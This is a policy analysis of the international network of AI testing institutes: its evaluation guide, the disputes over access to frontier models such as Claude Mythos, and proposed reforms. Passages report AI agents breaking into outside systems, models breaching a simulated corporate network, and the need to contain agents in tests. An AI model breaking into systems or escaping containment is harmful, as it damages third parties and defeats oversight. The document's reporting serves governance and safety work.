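The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 20-page guide for outside organisations that test AI models for businesses and governments. Its advice includes trying a test on a few questions before paying for a full run, keeping complete records of what the model wrote, and checking an automated judge against human graders.

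The guide also addresses the problem behind the three SQuAD2.0 scores. Evaluators should always grade responses in the same way, but how strictly they standardise prompts depends on what they want to learn. To find the most a model can do, they may need to tailor the prompt to it. They should then refine the prompt on one set of questions and report results from another, because results from the same questions would exaggerate the model's ability. The guide suggests setting aside 20–30% of the questions for this purpose.

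The guide places no obligations on the network's members. They do not have to follow its advice, run tests, share results or accept a partner's results in place of their own. This makes it a very shallow agreement by the standard of Downs and colleagues. That matters less for a common method, which needs no enforcement once everyone uses it, but the guide contains no plan for getting the institutes to adopt it.

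The guide is also narrow in scope. It covers tests that software can grade, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, and experiments on how much a model helps a person with a task such as an attack. Safeguards and agents were the subjects of the second and third exercises, so the guide omits much of what the members studied together in 2025. None of the 27 entries in its bibliography is a report on a joint exercise.

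The most important omission from the 2026 guide is how to interpret results. In 2024 the members made common approaches to interpreting tests one of their four priorities. Two institutes that follow the guide exactly could get the same score and still give their governments opposite advice about a model. The Network may cover some of the missing subjects later, and has said it will pay particular attention to agents next.

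### Retreat, or the price of American membership

One reading of the new name is that members retreated to the least contentious work. At the first meeting they had three urgent topics: AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. NIST announced more than $11 million from governments and charities for research on AI-generated content, and a joint statement on risk assessment. The 2026 guidance deals only with testing. The promised money was always exposed to national politics because each funder ran its own programme. USAID, the American aid agency, was to provide $3.8 million but closed in 2025.

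The Network's language also changed. In the 2024 mission statement, as ISED published it, the institutes aimed to advance AI safety. By 2026 the Network was writing mainly about measurement, trust and the confident adoption of AI.

The alternative reading is that the members made a realistic choice that kept the United States in the network. The American center stated its terms openly in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It wanted technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Officials with those instructions would have found it hard to defend a network for AI safety at home, and much easier to defend one for measurement.

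The Americans also got a good deal of what they wanted. NIST noted that the February principles reflected much of the center's work, including its draft guide to automated tests. The July guidance builds on that draft and repeatedly cites it for detail. Verdier would have expected a national agency to behave this way. The other members get a competent method with little effort and keep their link with Washington, so this is probably not a coordination failure. Relying on the American text is still a risk, because it was a draft when the Network adopted so much of it, and the center has since stopped publishing its research.

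No public document shows that the United States demanded the new name, and Britain had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Keeping the United States in the network was therefore a plausible motive, but probably not the only one. It also does not justify everything that followed, because nine members had tested safeguards and agents without the United States and could have continued while all ten agreed on something more modest.

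It is unclear whether they have. The British account of the Seoul meeting, a year after the third joint test, mentions no new one. The lack of a new test would be a coordination failure, an example of the joint-decision trap, if the nine still want such tests but are waiting for all ten to agree. It would not be a failure if their engineers were busy writing the guidance, or if the nine have decided that small private tests are more useful.

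### The break-ins of summer 2026

In several incidents in the summer of 2026, which developers then disclosed, AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The institutes had worked on closely related problems a year earlier. In the half of the third exercise that covered fraud and leaks, they gave agents imitation tools, partly so that a misbehaving agent could not affect the real world.

There is little public evidence of whether or how the Network responded to the incidents. The British account of the Seoul meeting does not mention them, but it dates from July, before most of the disclosures, so the omission is almost no evidence of inaction. Institutes could also have exchanged findings privately, and would have had good reason to if the details could help an attacker.

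A short technical note on how to contain an agent during a test would have been one useful response. A single institute could write it for all ten to use. The July guidance covers a small part of this. It advises evaluators to isolate test environments carefully and to switch off internet access that a test doesn't need, but it refers readers to other publications for the design of secure environments for agents.

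Members chose agents as their next subject before most of the incidents became public. The first guidance appeared 20 months after the pilot exercise that showed it was needed. At that pace, the lessons of the agent exercise would become common guidance in March 2027.

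## Who gets to test frontier models

The Network's first two joint exercises used models that anyone could download. An institute usually needs the developer's permission to test one of the strongest models before launch. In 2026, institutes outside the United States found that they might also need the US government's permission. Most of the trouble concerned Claude Mythos, a family of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

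### Britain in, Europe out

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the country's AI Security Institute had tested it too. The institute published an assessment within about a week of the announcement. It found a significant leap over earlier models but could not say whether Mythos would get into well-defended systems.

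European agencies had much less information. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic. Anthropic had not yet let the German agency test the model. The European Commission did not answer a question about whether its AI Office had access.

The Decoder blamed a shortage of technical capacity. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but it had struggled to fill senior posts and could not match private salaries, while the British institute could pay above standard rates. The law was also of limited help. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the AI Act, argued that Anthropic would have had binding obligations if it had put the model on the European market, which it had not. However, EU guidelines treat some internal use of a model as placing it on the market, for example when a service offered in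 the EU depends on it. It was therefore unclear whether the AI Office, the only member of the Network with power to demand access, could use that power for a model that its developer was holding back.

In late May, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The EU's member of the Network is the AI Office, not ENISA, so the other institutes would learn what ENISA found only if ENISA published it or if it told the Office and the Office passed it on.

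On 12 June the American government barred non-US nationals from using the new Mythos 5 and its restricted public version, Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In a House of Lords debate four days later, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. In response to concerns about its dependence, the British government pointed out that its institute had received both models before their release. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June.

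On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier. *UE obține acces la cel mai puternic model de inteligență artificială* (Sfrijan, 2026) reported that Regnier also said ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra. American developers were therefore not excluding Europeans entirely.

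### The White House request

The UK institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1. It wrote in a September letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to The Indian Express. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

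The reason is less certain. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report quoting an unnamed British government source who feared that the institute would lose access to the newest models more generally. Anthropic gave no reason at first, but said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones.

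On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Its unnamed sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, and neither company would comment.

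The senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official as adding "Because they're American companies" and claiming that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. On that account, Britain's access was delayed rather than refused. A delay that ended before launch would have done little harm, but selected American organisations had already been using Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks, so Britain had lost any chance to test it before release.

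The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had withdrawn the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. The announcement officially confirmed that Britain had access but said little about the dispute. Narayan spoke of working with Washington "to retain access", and ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to any model other than the one from Anthropic.

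When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is. He added that he was very confident the institute could test the latest models, according to NDTV Profit.

So far he has been right about OpenAI. On 1 December the institute published an evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, two weeks after its general release. OpenAI said British testers had worked on a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It is less clear whether they ever received Mythos 5.1. The government seldom clarifies such matters, and Narayan told Parliament in January that it does not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

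### Power or a missed agreement

Whether this was a coordination failure depends on what the US government wanted. The two middle columns of the table below describe two possible American governments, one that would gain from a discreet British test and one that would rather keep Britain out. The payoffs are again invented.

| Outcome | Washington, if it gains from a discreet test | Washington, if it prefers exclusion | London |
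|---|---|---|---|
| Britain cannot test | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Britain tests and keeps flaws secret until the US has fixed them | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Britain tests and the flaws leak early | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the British government gains from a discreet test, both countries prefer one to exclusion. A discreet test is worth 3 to each, while exclusion is worth 2 to the United States and 0 to Britain. But if the United States thinks Britain will keep the results secret with probability p, letting Britain test is worth 3p to it on average, which exceeds 2 only if p is above two thirds. If p is below that, the United States would exclude Britain even though a discreet test would have been better for both. An agreement on how to handle the results could fix this coordination failure.

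Washington gets 2 from excluding Britain and at most 1 from a British test, however discreet, so no reassurance will change its mind. Exclusion is then an exercise of power. But access is worth 3 to London and Washington loses only 1 by granting it, so London could offer a concession worth 2, leaving Washington with 3 and itself with 1. If such a concession was available and neither side proposed it, they missed an agreement that both would have preferred.

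The United States may well gain from British tests. The British institute has far more money than its American counterpart, and the Network's pilot exercise showed how a second tester can catch the first one's mistakes. Much of the software at risk is also the same in both countries, so a flaw that British testers find in it also affects American systems. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

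Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported a similar American argument against the June ban. In an open letter, security leaders, including executives at Adobe and Zoom, argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. The letter is only indirect evidence about British testing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, for independent evaluators and for defenders who use a model to find holes in their own networks, and the letter was about the defenders. The White House could accept the letter's whole argument and still want to see each model before any foreign government did.

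The terms of the October arrangement would be the best evidence of what Washington wanted. If they include rules on how long Britain must keep a flaw secret, Washington probably withheld access because it doubted British discretion. If Britain gave up something unrelated, Washington probably preferred to exclude Britain and agreed to access in return for the concession. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a single set of global standards for frontier AI is an obvious candidate for that concession, since LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* described it as a possible point of contention with Trump. Burnham evidently did not give it up, because at the end of November he was still promising to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency.

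Washington's treatment of other partners would also be useful evidence. If it let Canada or Japan test Mythos 5.1 under strict confidentiality, it was worried about Britain in particular. If it refused them all on any terms, it probably wanted the models to itself for a time. The date the request lapsed would help too. A request that lapsed when American officials finished their review would support the official explanation, but one that lapsed on the day of a ministerial phone call would not.

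On the evidence so far, the September request looks more like an exercise of power than a coordination failure. Washington acted alone, the official justified the request partly by the companies' nationality, and none of the reports mentions an offer to let Britain test under conditions. But the White House changed its mind within 17 days of the story appearing. It may have had little to lose by letting Britain back in. If so, the two governments could presumably have reached the same agreement before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

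The Network does not appear in any of these accounts, although both countries belong to it. The request reportedly came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, over which the American center has no authority. The Telegraph credited the reversal to Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited conversations between ministers and technology executives around a recent summit with King Charles III. The Network is made up of technical offices and has no comparable way to reach a president.

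### Separate deals and common work

An institute that can get models directly from developers has less need of partners. Suppose that a full set of test results on a new model is worth 10 to an institute, and that contributing to a shared programme has a downside of 4, made up of staff time, legal work and the risk of annoying a developer. An institute with no access of its own gains 6 by taking part. If an institute has already tested the model, its partners' results might be worth only 3 to it, so it would lose 1 by taking part. The institutes with the most to contribute therefore have the weakest reason to take part, and if they stay away, the others have little to share.

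Governments also spend money and political effort on keeping their own access. In April, months before the dispute, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, argued that Britain needed more control and leverage over AI (DSIT, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). In October the government gave its own institute another £120 million. On the same day it announced a laboratory for biological threats, to which OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute model credits worth up to twice the government's own funding (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). This arrangement gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models its institute tests, though there is no sign that it has softened any British test result.

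Separate deals can also weaken the members' bargaining position. The Commission negotiated for ENISA while Britain lobbied for its own institute, and the reports of the October reversal mention only Britain. Nine members asking together might have been harder to refuse, since a developer would have risked its reputation in nine countries. Britain may have done better alone, though. NDTV Profit calls what Britain secured "preferential access", and a joint request would have meant giving up that preference or waiting while Washington considered eight other governments. If so, the lack of a joint request was not a coordination failure for all nine. The other eight could have asked together without Britain, but most of them have less to offer a developer in return.

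### One tester for ten countries

The argument against these concerns is that testing is close to a best-shot task, in which the outcome depends on the strongest single effort, so the Network may need only one well-placed tester that shares its results. Britain has partly filled this role. European agencies that had no access to Mythos Preview in April could read the British assessment of it almost immediately.

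The December evaluation was more detailed. It used a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, which the institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had designed with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing. The institute had expected the test to remain too hard for models for several months. OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network was a simulation, so the result does not show that the models could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Ottawa and Seoul still got the main finding without having to run the test themselves.

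But if they relied on the public report, they got it two weeks after the model's release. An institute that has to advise its government before a launch needs to hear privately and sooner. In February 2025, British ministers promised to share the AI Security Institute's research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the institute lists informing allied governments among its tasks. Outsiders can't tell how much it passes on. "Allies" may not mean the whole Network, since Britain has close intelligence ties with Australia and Canada but not with Kenya. Burnham's latest offer is wider. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he is opening the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, though he did not say which ones or whether they would see results before launch.

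A shared report also cannot fully replace access to the model. Semafor reported in June that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU so that the EU could find and fix its own security flaws. Two British government pilots showed the value of this by using frontier models to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. A German official who reads the British assessment learns that Mythos is dangerous but not which German systems it could break into. ENISA's long negotiation therefore did not needlessly duplicate British work, even if some of its tests repeated British ones.

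Relying on Britain would also mean that if its institute lost access, the nine others would lose their supply of results. If the chance of that were 20% in a given year, a second tester with the same risk, in Japan for instance, would cut the chance of losing both to 4%, provided its access depended on separate decisions. A second tester would not help much if a single order from Washington could stop both, and the June ban covered every foreign national. The others would also inherit Britain's mistakes, as foreign aviation authorities inherited the FAA's.

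Such an order would cut off every tester except the American center. If the center had tested Mythos 5.1 and sent its findings to London, Britain would have lost much less by being excluded. But if the White House wants time to repair American systems, it has the same reason to withhold the findings as it has to withhold the model.

The institutes don't need permission to test open-weight models. Semafor put Chinese open models less than 12 months behind the frontier, which suggests that anyone will be able to download something comparable to Mythos Preview by about the spring of 2027. The institutes could prepare for that together now, whatever the US government decides about the next American model. But they would be testing such a model after its release, when attackers could download it too.

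## Proposals to counter inaction

The institutes don't need developers' permission to prepare for open-weight models as capable as Mythos Preview. But one institute has to write the plan, the others have to see the results, and all of them have to start before attackers do. Most proposals for improving the Network address one of these needs.

### A secretariat and three kinds of member

Shortly before the first meeting in San Francisco, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the Network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a body in its own right. It proposed a small secretariat to organise meetings, pass on information and deal with outside organisations, so that individual institutes would not have to keep joint projects going themselves. Britain and the United States would hold permanent seats because their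 institutes were the most developed, and one to three other members would join them in rotation.

Another proposal would create three tiers of membership. Core members would be countries with established institutes. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is still new, would join working groups and see some of the shared material but would not vote. Observers, such as companies and universities, would help with particular projects.

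Fewer voting members would make agreement easier. In the earlier example, where each member is 90% likely to accept a proposal, five members would all accept it 59% of the time, compared with 35% for ten. But all ten current members would in practice have to approve the tiers, and any that expected to become an associate could refuse. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some members might be disappointed with their formal status. The Network could avoid this dispute by keeping the ten as core members and using the lower tiers for newcomers, but there would still be ten votes.

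A secretariat also needs money. If it cost £1 million a year and the members paid equally, each would owe £100,000, which is about 0.15% of the British institute's budget and 1.3% of the American center's. Adan and colleagues suggest that a formula using factors such as GDP might eventually set the shares, with voluntary contributions until then. A GDP formula would require a very large payment from the American center, which has little money, and would count France's economy twice unless adjusted for France's EU membership. Voluntary contributions would encourage free riding.

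Turnover at the American center in 2026 has weakened the case for permanent seats, because a secretariat that relied on the center might have stopped working. Fixed terms would be safer, with seats going to institutes that send staff. Britain has coordinated the Network alone since December 2025. This costs less than a secretariat, but the work depends on British ministers staying interested.

### Goals, dates and a named institute

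CSIS, whose paper had financial support from Microsoft, wanted the members to do a few specific projects well. The members would publish a research agenda, perhaps list the risks they would test for, and meet about every six months. This takes only their agreement and some staff time. However, officials can choose easy goals and then achieve them, as Downs and colleagues suspected of many arms treaties. This is harder with a goal outsiders can check, such as finishing a test of agents in five languages by June.

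In 2024 CSIS thought it was too early to assign responsibilities to particular institutes, because most were only months old and some might not be ready. Nine of the ten have since completed two large joint exercises, so this reason is now much weaker. Assigning each task to one institute would remove the risk that nobody volunteers. The assigned institute could still fail to deliver, but it would be clear which one was responsible.

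In the earlier example, a test is worth 10 to each of ten institutes and takes 3 from the one that runs it. In the volunteer's dilemma, where all ten have to guess what the others will do, each averages 7 per test. If they take turns and always deliver, each averages 9.7, because it loses 3 only once in ten tests. If the institute whose turn it is fails to deliver with probability d, the average is 9.7(1 − d). This is more than 7 as long as d is below about 28%, so even a fairly unreliable rota would be an improvement.

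Naming one institute to test each frontier model might help less than the theory predicts, because large groups in laboratory experiments found volunteers more often than expected. But small groups did badly, and only a few institutes can test a given frontier model. Naming a backup would also help. If the two institutes each fail 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both fail only 4% of the time.

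Only the coordinator and the named institute have to agree to an assignment, which can be made with little more than an email. The serious objection is that the other institutes may wait for the one named, as European data protection regulators waited for Ireland when it was the lead authority. The AI institutes can avoid this because no law stops a second institute from starting the same work. Each assignment should therefore have a date after which a backup institute takes over. The work probably can't be divided evenly, since tests of unreleased models would fall mostly to Britain, but members without access to those models could take on translation, grading or software.

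### Sharing results without sharing the model

The other nine institutes benefit from a test only if they learn the result. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a way to decide what to pass on. Under this proposal, an institute first asks whether sharing the material would build trust, agreement or capacity. If so, it asks whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security, and whether the material contains a company's secrets. It shares the material if both answers are no, and withholds it from the Network if either is clearly yes.

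| What the British and American institutes would do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from setting up an institute, standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Test results after a model's release, unfinished research, forecasts of capabilities, detailed test methods |
| Withhold from the Network, perhaps share with a trusted ally | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights |

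The Network's guide and the two testing platforms it recommends already cover part of the first row, so the scheme would matter most for the second. There it would give partners more detail than the British institute publishes, but not earlier warning, because Thurnherr proposes withholding results from the whole Network until the model is released. Adan and colleagues likewise advised against arranging pre-deployment access through the Network. They thought that developers would want to choose their own partners and that the Network had no way to pressure them.

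Sharing test results needs the consent of the institute that ran the test, its government and usually the developer. In 2026 it may also have needed White House consent. Staff have to spend time sorting the material, and lawyers have to spend time clearing it. Thurnherr warns that a company with no legal duty to cooperate may tell an institute less if the institute shares too widely. The institute could reduce that risk by specifying in the access agreement, before the test, who will receive which results and when. This would also help the developer, since fewer institutes would need to ask it for separate access.

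Even a short private notice before a launch that a model is much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws might help. The notice could leave out which flaws and how the testers found them. The British institute could also tell partners in confidence which models it is testing, information that ministers refuse to give in public. That would prevent some duplication without revealing any results.

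Partners could also send tests to the institute that has the model. Kenya's institute might write prompts in Swahili for British engineers to run on an unreleased model in London. Kenyan graders would not need access to the model, but they would have to see its replies, and the developer would need to agree to that. Kenya might even be able to keep its questions secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites early prototypes of evaluation environments that keep test data private. Sending tests would partly solve the problem that Britain chooses them, although British engineers would still have to find time to run them.

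Too much sharing risks what Thurnherr calls a research monoculture. If nine institutes accept the tenth's results without checking any of them, they repeat the mistake that aviation authorities made with the 737 MAX. It is therefore worth having more than one institute run some tests.

### A registry of response plans

When an AI system causes harm, governments and companies may lose days finding out what the others intend to do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that they record their plans beforehand in a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose a set of possible emergencies. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans of the form "if this happens, we will do that", including what would trigger each plan and what resources they would commit. The public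 authority running the registry would compare the plans and look for gaps.

He suggested starting within one country, between two governments such as Britain and the United States, or among developers. The same idea could work among the ten institutes. Suppose one of the scenarios is an AI agent breaking into outside computer systems. In the first set of plans, the developer promises to restrict the agent once an institute has confirmed the problem, and the British institute promises to start testing once the developer has confirmed it. Neither would act, because each would be waiting for the other, though each plan looks responsible on its own. The registry's staff notice this, and Britain agrees to start testing after any credible report.

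Six months later, the scenario occurs.

| Time | Event | Plan on file |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | A bank in Nairobi tells the Kenyan institute that a hired AI agent has used stolen passwords to enter other companies' systems | The bank reports any such break-in at once |
| Monday, 15:00 | The Kenyan institute sends the agent's logs to the coordinator, the developer and the cloud company | Kenya shares logs within six hours |
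| Monday, 17:00 | The cloud company stops the automatic deletion of its own records | It preserves evidence within two hours of a notice |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | British engineers reproduce the behaviour in three of 20 attempts | Britain reports within two days, or Singapore takes over |
| Wednesday, 18:00 | The developer blocks the agent from logging in to outside systems, in every country | It acts within six hours of an institute's confirmation |
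| Thursday, 09:00 | All ten governments send banks and power companies the same warning, which Canada has drafted | Canada writes one text for everyone |

Each of these steps would still be possible without the registry, but the Kenyan institute might spend Monday looking for the right person to call. If the British plan had not been corrected, the developer and the British institute might still be waiting for each other on Thursday.

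Each participant has to consent only to its own plan. Mengesha thinks a minimal registry needs only scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. In the more demanding full version, participants might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power for good plans, and might forfeit a bond if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. National governments or the EU would have to impose these terms because the Network could not.

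Countries do seem to lack such arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used public information to assess 24 countries. It found that 14 had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, but only seven had them for warning one another across borders, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and only six for reporting incidents and near misses. Public information would miss secret channels, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

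The main doubt about the registry is whether participants would keep their promises. Mengesha supports it with Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 experiment, which he takes to show that people stop cooperating when they are unsure how others will respond. But the players in that experiment had announced their contributions beforehand, much as participants in a registry would, and most still broke their pledges when the threshold was very uncertain and extra contributions no longer paid off. A registry would therefore help with easy steps, such as sending logs or sharing a draft warning, but a promise to switch off a profitable product probably needs to be backed by a bond or a law.

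Mengesha argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions learn by practising. He also admits that participants may file plans they cannot carry out, or feel prepared just because they filed one. Exercises would expose some of these problems. In April 2026, for example, the World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise to practise its response to a major disease outbreak, as the World Internet Conference notes. The institutes could rehearse the break-in scenario in a day with invented logs.

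### Starting without everyone

A joint project can also stall because one member never says yes or no. The coordinator could circulate a plan and give members 30 days to join. After that, any three members that had joined could begin the work and publish the result under their own names. The others could join later but not stop the work. If each of ten members independently had a 50% chance of joining, at least three would join about 95% of the time, but all ten only 0.1% of the time.

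Members that want to act could agree to proceed without the others after a set date, which would require only the participants' consent. In 2024 CSIS described the Network's default rule as consensus or opting in, and nine members held two exercises without the United States, so the change would mostly consist of adding the deadline. Adan and colleagues similarly proposed temporary working groups for particular projects. Mengesha argues that lasting cooperation often begins with a few partners and expands as trust grows, provided that their procedures are compatible.

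A reluctant institute could use the rule to stay out and still read the results. This does little harm for a single test, because one good test can serve everyone, but Barrett's model suggests that too few institutes would join a long programme of work. The participants could then publish their methods but share detailed results only among themselves for a few months, which would give the others a reason to take part. The rule also cannot help when the missing member controls something the project needs. Three institutes could start testing an open-weight model without the United States, but not an unreleased American model that the US government wants to keep in the country.

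### Screening, peer review and publicity

An institute may still decide that contributing is not worth the effort. Securities regulators accepted IOSCO's screening because signing gave them the right to ask for help. Similarly, an AI institute that passed a security check could receive the results that Thurnherr proposes sharing case by case. The check would cover who can open a file, whether staff have clearance and whether national law lets the institute keep the results secret.

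Only institutes with results to share would have to agree to this. It would take much less work than IOSCO's seven verification teams do, because there are only ten members to check. CSIS also suggested screening newcomers for expertise and capacity. Either check could exclude the poorest institutes. Kenya's institute might fail a security check, although the others relied on it to grade the Swahili responses in the joint tests. One remedy would be a second list, like IOSCO's, for institutes still working towards the standard. Richer members could pay for secure computers for institutes on that list, and would get better tests in other languages in return.

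Screening works less well when applicants can already get most of what they want, as the slow uptake of IOSCO's enhanced memorandum suggests. If Britain publishes most of its results anyway, few institutes will rewrite their security rules to see the rest.

The case for peer review depends on what members would review. The largest economies and, to some extent, banks backed the money-laundering task force, but banks will not avoid a country because its AI institute is slow. Developers might prefer to work with a well-reviewed institute, but they might equally prefer one that asks fewer questions. A closer model is the Basel Committee's review of national banking rules, which led members to correct many technical flaws. Each year, one institute could rerun part of another's test and publish any differences, much as the Network's pilot exposed an error in Singapore's first score.

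The institute under review would have to consent and hand over its code, and the reviewer's engineers would have to spend a few weeks on the review. Reviewers may also go easy on colleagues who will later review them. This matters less when the review produces a number, which is harder to soften than an opinion.

Published monitoring needs even less, since the coordinator could simply keep a public page listing each task, the institute responsible, the due date and whether the work is finished. The Basel experience suggests that this would help institutes that already intend to do the work, though it would do little for an institute whose minister has reassigned its engineers. Seeing others delay may also have encouraged some governments to postpone Basel's market-risk rules. That risk is smaller here because an institute does not lose business by finishing a translation before its partners.

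CSIS proposed rewarding members more directly, by giving them influence in proportion to the time, money and expertise they contribute. It expected this to favour Britain and the United States, and wanted the United States to earn its leadership through the resources it committed. All ten members would have to accept the arrangement, and the smaller ones might lose interest if two governments decided everything. Measuring contributions against each institute's budget would be fairer. Singapore, for example, would gain influence because its small institute has led much of the joint testing.

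### Paris and the G20

Some governments are acting outside the Network. On 9 November 2026, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The American Treasury secretary joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The British and Japanese prime ministers took part, but their countries did not sign either.

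The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer accountability, and better sharing of information and early warnings, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Libnanews (2026) adds that developers would disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The directory could help every institute, including those with no access of their own. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews, and Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the call lacks means of enforcement.

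Companies have signed Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whereas the Network has no company signatories. But the call's evaluation framework could duplicate the Network's guidance. The signatories promise to build on existing frameworks, and they list earlier efforts that include a G7 process and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul, but not the Network. France and Canada belong to both groups, so they could propose the Network's guide as the starting point for the call's framework. This would take little effort, though the other signatories would have to agree.

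Britain plans to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise, according to Libnanews. The G20 includes the United States and China. Its leaders can trade concessions that technical officials cannot, and they took over from the banking and securities regulators during the 2008 financial crisis.

But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block an agreement. After the meeting on the Paris call, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states might monitor models in different ways, Libnanews reports. Burnham's single set of global standards may therefore be too ambitious. A more realistic use of the presidency would be to ask the institutes for one piece of work before the leaders meet, such as guidance on containing agents.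 That would give the Network a deadline without requiring every government to adopt the same rules.

### Working with China

China has no seat in the Network but takes part in other efforts. The World Internet Conference reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. That month, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report, and the first UN dialogue on governing AI took place in Geneva. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries start with joint evaluations and exchanges of methods, then gradually explore recognising one another's results. The Network is taking a similar approach. If the two efforts remain separate, developers could face two sets of tests, and neither group of countries would know how to interpret the other's results.

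Cooperation between rivals also has risks, of which Bucknall and colleagues identify four. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden flaw in shared software. They judged these risks easier to manage in work on verification and common protocols than in work on shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, and common protocols include a definition of an AI incident. Joint testing is harder partly because it might reveal how to get dangerous abilities out of a model. These are expert judgments rather than measurements, and they did not rule out work in the harder areas.

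Limited cooperation has Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the designs could be explained without revealing much about the weapons. A method for stopping an AI agent from escaping its test environment might be shareable for the same reasons, as long as it did not also reveal how to make the agent more capable.

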